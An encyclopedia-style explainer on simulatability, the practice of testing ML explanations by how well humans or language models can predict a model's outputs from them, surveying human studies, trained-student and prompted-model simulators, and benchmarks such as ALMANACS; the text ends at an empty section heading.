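# Simulatability as a test of explanations when the predictor is an AI

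## What it means to simulate a model from an explanation

Simulatability measures how well someone can predict a machine-learning model's behaviour. In most current research, the predictor has an explanation of the model, and researchers use simulatability to test that explanation. A reader who understands a good explanation of how a model decides should be able to predict its next decision.

The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models understandable. A modern neural network is a very long calculation over millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set by a training process. Researchers have many ways of explaining such calculations, but no set of correct explanations to compare the results with. They can instead have a reader use an explanation to predict what the model will do, because anyone can check a prediction against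 the model's behavior. Researchers designed this test for human readers, but today a language model, meaning a neural network that produces text, often does the reading and predicting.

### Two meanings of the word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used "simulatability" for a property of a model on its own. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A lending rule that adds up three weighted factors easily qualifies. Lipton didn't define "reasonable" exactly, but he thought the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. He also noted that the work of running a model doesn't always grow with its size. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, may have thousands of branches, but any one input follows a single short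 path. By this definition, a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network, so it is unreliable to assume, as many do, that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked 1,000 people to run decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand on a given input, and then to say what the output would be if the input changed slightly. The researchers expected people to become slower and less accurate as the number of operations grew.

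*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes a less laborious test, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output without having to reproduce its calculation. From here on, "simulatability" means only this ability to predict the output.

An explanation can allow simulation in one of these two senses but not the other. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, point out that an "explanation" consisting of a copy of the model's parameters would allow perfect simulation with almost no comprehension, since anyone with the copy could run it and read off the answer. Conversely, one good sentence might let a person predict the behavior of a network too large for anyone to work through.

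### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The test has three roles: the target model, whose behaviour needs explaining; the explainer, which produces the explanation; and the simulator, which reads the explanation and predicts the target's behaviour. The explainer may be a person, an algorithm or another model. When a language model explains its own answer, it is both target and explainer, and the result is a self-explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) allows the simulator to be either a human or a trained model. Some papers call the target the "reference model" or "task model", and the simulator the "predictor".

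In forward simulation, the simulator receives an input and predicts the target model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim specified that the prediction must match the model's output "regardless of the true output". If the model is going to misclassify a tumour, the simulator must predict that wrong classification to be scored as correct.

Forward simulation can become trivial when the explanation is of the same case the participant has to predict, because some explanations show the model's output or a probability that nearly determines it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore showed participants explanations of one set of cases and tested them on another.

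In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees an input, the target's output and an explanation of that output. The experimenter then alters the input, and the simulator predicts the target's new output. Doshi-Velez and Kim had used the name for a different task, in which a person must say what to change to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal reversed the task because supplying the edits scales better than asking people to invent them, and their version is the one used today.

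*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates simulation with two heart patients whose profiles differ only in age. A language model gives them opposite diagnoses. A simulator that sees an explanation of the first diagnosis has a chance of predicting the second if the explanation mentions the role of age, but not if it focuses on chest pain.

### Four kinds of explanation

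A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. One well-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs on them, and fits a linear model that holds only for inputs close to the original. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, describes a deliberately bad image classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, and LIME's attribution highlighted the snow. Of 27 graduate students, 12 named snow as a possible cue before they saw any explanations, and 25 did afterwards. A student who has noticed the snow can also predict how the classifier will label a wolf on grass.

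Written rationales are free text, usually from the target model itself. The model may write one after its answer, as a justification, or before it, as step-by-step reasoning called a chain of thought. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its rationale cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. The researchers then swapped the sexes. A simulator relying on the rationale would predict that the car drives on again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

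Concept explanations describe what a model has computed on the way to its output, in terms that people recognise. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) uses stripes as one such concept. An analyst collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, records the network's activations (its internal numbers) for both, and finds the direction in activation space that separates them. Other methods look for such directions without choosing the concepts in advance, then describe each one by the words that go with it. For example, in a model that sorts biographies by profession, a concept supporting "dentist" is shown as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026).

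A label for a neuron or feature describes one part inside a network. A neuron is one of the network's basic units, and its label is a short phrase for the kind of text that makes it active. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often label features instead. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the activations into a longer list with only a few entries active at once, then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry is a feature. One label in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

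When the explanation is a label, the simulator predicts the activity of the neuron or feature, not the target's final output. Given the football label, the simulator should predict activity on a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and none on a sentence about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Prediction is appealing partly because it can put very different kinds of explanation, such as a map of scores over an image and a paragraph of reasoning, on one scale. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared attributions with self-generated rationales. They turned the attributions into sentences of the form "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" so that the same simulator could read both.

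### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers conflated plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures is plausible enough, but the swapped case is strong evidence that it was not faithful.

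Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's mistake has legal consequences. Lipton had already warned that optimising explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible" ones.

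People's ratings of an explanation measure how plausible it is, not how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation is an approximation and must differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs.

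Recent work often distinguishes another quality, utility. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines it by whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals. Utility does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right moments and make better decisions, even though the highlighting is unrelated to what the model relied on.

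Prediction seemed to offer a way to test an explanation's faithfulness without asking anyone to rate the explanation. Hase and colleagues argued against the practice at the time of scoring a model's explanations by their resemblance to human-written ones. Suppose the right answer to a question is A and the model answers B. An explanation that argues for A will resemble the human one and score well, even though it cannot be why the model answered B. A simulation test instead checks the simulator's predictions against the model's own behaviour, so a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions and score poorly, however fluent it is.

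Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related approach for explanations that are themselves small programs, such as lists of rules. A researcher can run the rules and count how often they agree with the model. Prose can't be run like a program, so in forward simulation a reader uses the explanation to predict the model's output.

Mayne and colleagues state the principle that if an explanation is faithful, people who read it should get better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. It does not follow that an explanation which helps must be faithful, and researchers disagree about how far successful prediction supports that conclusion. Some make a more modest claim. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for instance, treats simulatability as a measure of how useful explanations are.

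### The gain over a baseline

Take an invented case. A target model approves or refuses loan applications and writes a rationale for each decision. An experimenter alters 100 of the applications and asks a simulator to predict the new decisions. With the original application and decision in view but no rationale, the simulator is right on 70 of the 100. With the rationale added, it is right on 79. The simulatability gain is the difference:

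accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it = 79% − 70% = 9 percentage points

The simulator had 30 cases left to improve on. With the rationales, it got a net 9 more right, which is 9/30, or 30%, of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues call this share Normalized Simulatability Gain.

The 79% figure alone is not very informative, because the simulator achieved most of that accuracy before reading any explanation. A simulator can reach 70% in several ways without one. If the target refuses 70 of the 100 altered applications, always answering "refuse" is enough. If the target is a sensible lender, the simulator can judge the applications itself and will usually agree with the target. If most of the alterations are small, repeating the original decision will often be correct. In tasks with two possible answers, Hase and Bansal's participants, who had studied examples of a model's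 predictions but no explanations, were right about 63% of the time on text and 71% on tables of personal data.

Now suppose another team reports 85% for its explanations of a different loan model, compared with the earlier 79%. If that model refuses nearly everyone and the simulator scores 84% without the explanations, they have added one point, about 6% of the possible improvement. If the simulator had scored 88% without them, the explanations would have made its predictions less accurate.

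The subtraction measures the explanation's effect only if the explanation is the only difference between the two conditions. In Hong and Roth's procedure, the simulator first sees the original input, the target model's answer and the altered input, and then sees the same material plus the explanation. Hase and Bansal also balanced their cases between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, so that knowing the true answer would not be enough to predict the model's.

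The normalised figure needs care when the baseline is high, because a single case can change it a lot. A simulator that goes from 98 to 99 correct out of 100 has achieved half of the possible improvement.

A gain is also a net figure. A gain of nine points could mean that the rationales corrected nine predictions and spoiled none, or that they corrected fifteen and spoiled six. The first result is much better evidence that the rationales help. If they made no difference and predictions changed at random, a split as lopsided as nine to none would occur about once in 250 experiments, and one as lopsided as fifteen to six about once in 13.

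Hong and Roth found that reading the target's chain of thought could either correct the simulator's prediction or make it wrong. For a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, their simulator first predicted that the target would give a date. It then read in the target's chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and correctly switched to predicting no answer. For a question about who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, the simulator predicted the target's answer correctly without the chain of thought, but switched to a wrong prediction after reading it.

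Subtracting a baseline doesn't correct for explanations that give the answer away, a problem Hase and colleagues call label leakage. If the loan model's rationale for an application ends with "so I refuse", and the simulator has to predict the decision on that same application, it can score 100%, gaining the full 30 points, without learning anything about why the model refuses people.

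## What studies with human predictors found

Before language models could act as simulators, researchers tested explanations on people. They paid students or online workers to study a model's explanations and predict its outputs, then counted the correct predictions. Some explanations improved predictions on some kinds of data, but most had no measurable effect, partly because several of the tests were small.

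### Predicting from examples, formulas and rules

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Its method summarises a large collection of images with prototypes, which are typical examples, and criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Participants looked at six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of the groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen photographs, and 56% with the full collection of 100 photographs per species, which also took them longest.

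This was a pilot with four participants. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a machine-learning journal club, listed the number of subjects among his questions about it. The scores had standard deviations of 20 to 41 percentage points, so the gap between 87.5% and 75% could easily be chance. Participants also did not have to predict a model's mistakes, because the right answer was the group the animal belonged to.

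*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They used an actual model, a formula that estimates the price of a New York apartment from either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same price for every ordinary apartment, so any difference in people's answers had to come from the presentation. After ten practice apartments, participants in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict for twelve new ones.

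People who saw the two-feature formula came closest to predicting the model's output. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula, although they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

Seeing the model's formula also did not help people catch its mistakes. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model, which adds $350,000 per bathroom, priced it far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than participants who could not. In a later experiment, participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the gap nearly disappeared. Apparently, people can know how a model makes its predictions and still not notice when one is badly wrong.

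When people guess what a model will predict for an apartment's price, it is hard to know how much they rely on their own idea of what apartments cost. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using fictional aliens. Participants were told that a machine-learning system had worked out each alien's taste in food, or the medicines that suited its symptoms, and they saw the system's rules in full. Each question concerned a different alien, to discourage participants from generalising.

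The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of specially defined concepts in them, and how often terms recurred. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time participants took to answer correctly, and each new line added about one second. No kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. Participants had more trouble when they had to say whether a recommendation would still be right, or still be wrong, after one observation changed. In five of the six experiments they took significantly longer over this than over a plain prediction, and they made more errors.

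Because the rules were the entire model, a patient participant could get every answer right. The alien experiments therefore measure how much effort it takes to use a complete explanation. They don't test whether an incomplete explanation, the only kind anyone has for a large neural network, contains enough information to be useful.

### The before-and-after protocol

Hase and Bansal took up that question in 2020 with two neural networks. One sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and the other predicted from a person's records whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each test paired one of five explanation methods with one kind of data. The forward test had four stages:

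1. Participants study 16 examples, with the true answer and the network's prediction for each, but no explanations.
2. They predict the network's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the network's output on the same new inputs again, still without any explanation of those inputs.

The change in accuracy from stage 2 to stage 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. The counterfactual test has only two stages. Participants predict the network's output on altered inputs, first without explanations of its original predictions and then with them.

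Without stage 2, anything people had learned from the 16 examples would be attributed to the explanations. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had included this baseline. They repeated the same inputs in stage 4 so that an easier set of questions could not be mistaken for improvement. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs, so participants could not copy answers from LIME's explanations, which included the network's predicted output.

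The income network was right about 83% of the time, so on an ordinary sample a person who knew the true answers could score about 83% by giving them as predictions, without learning anything about the network. Balancing the test inputs between the network's right and wrong predictions reduced that score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, an altered input had an even chance of keeping its original prediction, so repeating that prediction would also score about 50%. Participants had to answer every question. If they could have skipped some, a method whose explanations covered only a few cases might have looked better than it was.

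Under these conditions, LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20). A prototype method, which shows the stored example most similar to the input, raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (roughly 1 to 18). Three other methods had no clear effect: a short rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, a path of small edits that ends by reversing it, and a combination of these two with LIME and the prototype method. On film reviews, no method clearly helped. The largest estimated gain was 3.8 points, with an interval from about −7 to +15.

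Even the two positive results need some caution. Hase and Bansal reported 20 estimates (five methods, two kinds of data and two kinds of test), and about one in 20 would cross the usual threshold for significance even if explanations had no effect. But as they acknowledged, the study may also have missed real gains because its intervals were so wide.

One failure shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help people predict the network's output. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", two other words changed, and the rating became negative. The rule-based explanation gave "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive rating, which may well be true but doesn't help with a sentence that lacks the word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right after people had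 seen the explanations.

### Separate groups of participants

By stage 4, participants have gone over the same examples twice and are answering the same questions a second time, so practice alone could improve their scores. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and added that showing people the true answers could bias them. Practice probably added little on film reviews, where the changes for the five methods ranged from −2 to +4 points. But no group went through both rounds without explanations, so we can't tell how much of LIME's 11-point gain came from practice.

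Colin and colleagues assigned each participant to one condition. Some people learned only from images and an image classifier's predictions. Others also saw a heatmap, a feature attribution marking the regions that influenced the prediction. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case seeing any heatmap makes people pay closer attention. Everyone completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images, and the test images had no heatmaps. The researchers collected data from 1,150 online workers and, after screening, analysed data from about 720.

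The heatmaps helped with some images but not others. One classifier was trained, like LIME's, to tell wolves from huskies by the background. Averaged over the three rounds, people without heatmaps predicted its output correctly 62% of the time, and people with Grad-CAM, the best of six methods, did so 82% of the time. For two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart, people scored 75% without heatmaps and 85% with the best method, Saliency, which had helped little with the huskies. For kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused, people scored 60% without heatmaps. No method significantly improved on that, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score, 54%. People shown the irrelevant heatmaps did slightly worse than people shown none on the huskies and foxes, and slightly better on the leaves.

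Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a heatmap shows where the important part of an image is, but not what about it matters. Snow is easy to recognize as the cue once a heatmap highlights it, but if the heatmap highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still has to work out whether the classifier is responding to its length, width or outline, and the ears of the two species look much alike. In their data, the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar, though with only three pairs of classes, this is suggestive at best. But *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites a similar failure, in which heatmaps did not help people predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about pictures.

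LIME's success on the income records fits this account, since the columns in a table have names and need little further interpretation. But its failure on film reviews fits less well, because the words it highlights are also easy to read.

Some heatmaps might also fail because they lack faithfulness. Colin and colleagues tested this with a standard automatic measure, which removes the regions that a heatmap marks as most important and records how far the classifier's score falls. Methods that did well on this measure did not help people more and, if anything, helped slightly less.

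### Ratings compared with predictions

Hase and Bansal also used a much simpler test, asking participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation revealed the reasons behind the network's prediction. The combination of four methods got the second-highest average rating on both kinds of data, yet it raised accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal also analyzed individual answers in the counterfactual test, where people rated an explanation while using it to make a prediction. They found no evidence that people predicted better with the explanations they rated more highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for income records. These ranges allow for a modest relationship, but ratings that are such a poor guide to accuracy can't replace the prediction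 test.

Lage and colleagues found what looks like the opposite: when people took longer over a type of question, they also rated it as harder. But the study asked how difficult the rules were to use, and people can feel effort more directly than they can feel whether an explanation has given them the right idea about a model. Lage and colleagues also warned that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, which may be why participants preferred the quick questions.

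Stated confidence was not a much better guide. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, participants reported more confidence in the visible two-feature formula than in the hidden eight-feature one, but their own price estimates followed the visible formula no more closely than the hidden one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

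### Why researchers looked for a substitute

A human test need not be expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one set of images at $50, which they considered modest. Finding suitable people can be harder. Lage and colleagues paid $3 for a session of about 19 minutes and excluded more than half of their 900 recruits, nearly all because they failed the practice questions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, notes that this filter may have inflated the accuracy figures. The filter also left a rather narrow sample, with 93% of participants from the United States and Canada.

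Participants can also take in only so much. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember in the prediction rounds what they had learned from the 16 examples, and some had to leave before the end. An explanation may therefore fail such a test because of the reader's memory. Later researchers tried to reduce the strain. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* alternated training with testing, and Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training images. Kim and colleagues had already imposed a break after every question to limit fatigue. Short sessions are easier on participants but produce fewer answers per person, so researchers need more people to detect a gain of a few points.

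Prior beliefs are harder to remove. A study with invented rules can use aliens, but a study of a real film review classifier has to use film reviews, and participants will have opinions about them. Balancing stops those opinions from raising the score, but participants can still rely on them.

Researchers turned to model simulators mainly because they needed large numbers of predictors. Fifteen training images can introduce a person to a heatmap method, and the person can then apply what they learned to every test image. But a language model writes a new self-explanation for each answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that testing even one explanation is expensive, because people must judge several counterfactual inputs.

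In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared concept explanations across many models and datasets, in 24,560 experimental settings. They worried that superficial details of a study can sway human participants, and used a language model instead. According to Poché and colleagues' 2026 replication, a single run yields 20 predictions, about as many as one participant in Colin and colleagues' study made for $1.40. At that rate, human participants would have cost around $34,000 in payments alone, compared with about $7 for the language model.

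Researchers still used human participants in some studies. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a before-and-after design with both people and language models. Researchers also used the older human results to check substitutes for human predictors, which are of little use unless they succeed and fail with the same explanations as people do. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared the forward simulation accuracy of algorithms trained to make the predictions with that of the students in Hase and Bansal's study.

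## Putting a model in the predictor's place

Researchers build AI simulators in two ways. They train a new model to imitate the target, with explanations as extra training material, or they put the explanations in a prompt and ask an existing language model to predict what the target will do. The same explanation can score well with one kind of simulator and badly with the other, so it matters which kind was used.

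### Training a student

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of graduate admissions. Someone who wants to know how a committee decides can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also gave a reason for each decision, this person should predict future decisions better, and the improvement measures how useful the reasons are. A reason like "We received far too many applications" adds nothing, since it would fit any rejection.

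In these experiments, the predictor is a neural network, called the student, that learns to predict a target model's outputs. The researchers train one student on inputs and the target's outputs, and another on the same data plus explanations. Both students then predict the target's outputs on new inputs. The simulatability gain is the second student's accuracy minus the first's.

Neither student is given explanations of the new inputs, which prevents the explanations from simply giving away the target's answers. Suppose an explanation of a film review highlights the first tenth of the words whenever the target's verdict is positive, and the next tenth whenever it is negative. A simulator given these highlights at test time could infer every verdict from their position. If a student is given them only in training, it learns nothing useful and may do worse. With 1,000 training reviews, one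 student in the study matched the target 91.5% of the time when trained without explanations and 82.8% of the time when trained with these highlights.

The explanations here are highlighted words, and Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of teaching the student from them. One penalises the student during training for attending to words outside the highlights. The other gives it a second task, predicting which words the explanation highlights.

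The study compared seven attribution methods on a target that classifies film reviews, with each method highlighting a tenth of the words. The best highlights came from the target's own attention weights, which set how much each word influences the network's internal summary of the text. These highlights raised the same student's accuracy in predicting the target's outputs from 91.5% to 93.9%, while LIME's left it at 91.3%. The ranking of the methods was moderately stable across different students and training procedures, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1.

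Some of the larger gains may not be due entirely to the explanations. A weaker student, trained on 4,000 reviews with the second task, went from 71.1% to 78.1% with the attention highlights. But it reached 75.8% with randomly chosen words, so much of that gain may have come from the extra task.

The gains also shrink as the student sees more examples. In a question-answering test, explanations added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 points with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000, apparently because the student could by then learn all it needed from the target's outputs. The method therefore works only if the student is at some disadvantage, usually because it is a simpler model than the target or has less training data (*Learning to Scaffold*, 2022). In effect, the score measures how many examples a good explanation can replace.

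Pruthi and colleagues also tested human students. Thirty crowdworkers read 40 film reviews with highlights, then predicted the target's verdict on 20 reviews without any. Those who had studied LIME's highlights were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention highlights and 75% for random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with ten people per group the study had no realistic chance of detecting a gain of two or three points. The results are therefore weak evidence that the human and automated tests conflict. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* cites the difference between the human results and those of the trained student models as a sign that the automated test was never meant to reproduce a human one, which is true of the test's design.

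### Prompting a general model

A prompted simulator needs no training on the target. It reads the explanation when it makes its prediction, as a human participant in a counterfactual test would.

Hong and Roth tested both kinds of simulator on the same explanations. Three small language models, the targets, answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini's exact-match accuracy rose by 18 to 24 points, depending on the target, when it read the target's chain of thought, and by 10 to 17 points when it was told which sentence had most influenced the target's first answer. A justification written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points, and naming the most influential word added almost nothing.

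The researchers then trained small student models on the targets' answers and explanations. Only chain-of-thought explanations consistently helped these students. For attributions, the ranking of gains from the prompted simulator was barely correlated, or even negatively correlated, with the ranking from the students. Each comparison used only three targets and two ways of scoring, so the exact correlations mean little, but the overall pattern is plausible. Training a student tests what a model can learn from explanations and apply to new cases, while prompting a simulator tests what a model can get from an explanation by reading it. For example, a sentence from a passage can help a reader answer another question about that passage without teaching a student anything about how the target treats other passages.

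The information an AI predictor gets from an explanation may not be specific to the target model. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini Llama 3's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two target models. Its accuracy rose by about 18 points on average, compared with 24 points when it predicted Llama 3 itself. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reasoning about the passage that any of the models might have followed.

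### ALMANACS

Mills and colleagues built an early benchmark around a prompted simulator. They avoided questions with objectively correct answers, to make it harder for an explanation to help the simulator without containing any information about the target. For example, if a target usually answers calculus questions correctly, an explanation that only taught calculus would help the simulator predict its answers.

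ALMANACS instead asks yes-or-no questions about invented scenarios on twelve topics related to safety, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power seeking. Each scenario is a template with five blanks, each with 15 possible phrases. The researchers kept the templates on which simple methods generalised worst. They also reserved some phrases for the test questions, so that a simulator could not succeed just by interpolating between cases it had seen.

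The simulator, GPT-4, saw the ten training questions most similar to the test question, with the target's probability of answering "yes" to each. In the explanation conditions it also saw an explanation of each of those ten answers, but never one for the test question. It then had to predict the target's probability of "yes". The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability *y* and the prediction *p*:

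*y* log(*y*/*p*) + (1 − *y*) log((1 − *y*)/(1 − *p*))

A perfect prediction scores 0, and higher is worse. With natural logarithms, predicting 60% when the truth is 80% scores about 0.09.

Mills and colleagues tested explanations of two target models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compared four kinds: a contrasting question, meaning a similar one to which the target had given a clearly different answer; the target's own written rationale; and lists of the 25 most important words according to either attention or integrated gradients, a method that traces how the output changes as the input is gradually filled in. Without explanations, GPT-4's average scores, where lower is better, were 0.10 for the smaller target and 0.08 for the larger. With explanations, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the smaller target and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the larger, so no method reliably helped.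 Some effects were larger on single topics. Contrasting questions improved the score on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15 for the smaller target, while rationales worsened the score on situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27 for the larger.

Mills and colleagues included attention and integrated gradients because both had been among the best methods for Pruthi and colleagues' trained students. The tasks and targets were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a method that helps a trained student won't necessarily help a prompted model.

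To test whether GPT-4 was simply bad at using explanations, the researchers replaced the target with a simple formula and wrote explanations they knew to be informative. A vague description of which phrases mattered improved GPT-4's score from 0.54 to 0.30 (lower is better), and the formula's actual weights improved it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, but it had a lot of room to improve, since its starting score was worse than the 0.41 it would have got by always predicting the average. With the real targets it was already doing fairly well, so a modest benefit would have been harder to see. The result also concerns one simulator from 2023 and two small targets, and a newer model might get more out of the same explanations.

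### Do people and models make the same predictions?

For each follow-up question in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, three people decided whether a model's explanation implied an answer and, if so, which one. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same task and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Who is compared | Factual yes-or-no questions | Choosing the preferred of two replies |
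|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. This is decent evidence for using GPT-4 in place of people on the factual questions, but much weaker evidence on the replies, because people hardly agreed among themselves there. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's judgments were less noisy than the human ones. That may be true, but the low agreement also means that there was no consistent human judgment for GPT-4 to match.

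Part of the disagreement came from the task. One explanation answered a question about whether monkeys outlive people by comparing their average lifespans. Some annotators thought it implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

A more basic limitation is that the study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether an explanation *improves* a person's predictions as much as a model's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026, included such a condition. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, answering yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Each target gave a chain of thought and, separately, a justification after its answer. The simulators then predicted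 the target's answers to seven kinds of follow-up question. Language models wrote three of these kinds without much constraint. The other four made specific changes: adding a relevant fact, replacing a key term, strengthening or weakening a word like "all", or supposing that some condition was different.

The human simulators were 28 student volunteers. They worked only on GPT-4's answers, with 50 starting questions and seven follow-ups to each. They had to guess "yes" or "no" every time and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The model simulators were GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1.

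People's accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. The models seemed to benefit far more than people did, with average gains of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1.

Unlike the people, the models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's chain of thought, its accuracy on follow-up questions written by GPT-4 rose from 66% to 81%. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 86% to 88%. Most of the gain came from attempting 92% of the questions instead of 77%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its gain would have been about 7 points, not 15. Becoming willing to answer is useful if the answers are right, but the 15-point gain doesn't measure the same thing as the people's 2-point gain.

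The paper concludes that explanations help both people and models, which overstates the evidence for people. With 100 predictions for each kind of question, a 2-point gain is 14 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and rather worrying if accuracy barely moved.

People and models also benefited from different explanations. People gained most, 6 points, when the follow-up question included an added fact. GPT-4.1 gained only 1 or 2 points on these questions, because it already attempted nearly all of them and got about 80% right. On the three sets of questions written by language models, GPT-4.1 gained 15 to 20 points, while people's accuracy changed by only −2 to +1 points. GPT-3.5's yes-or-no predictions matched people's about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1's matched an average of 57% of the time, so the stronger model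 was, if anything, a worse substitute for people. Two simulators guessing at random would agree about half the time.

ALMANACS produced a milder version of the same result. Mills and colleagues had ten people each spend 40 hours on a sample of its questions, with the same ten examples that GPT-4 saw. Overall, no explanation method clearly helped the people either. But on hiring decisions, rationales and lists of important words helped them, while GPT-4 did equally well without explanations. GPT-4 was also more accurate than the people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues conclude that explanations may still help human readers when the benchmark shows no benefit.

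### How an AI reader differs

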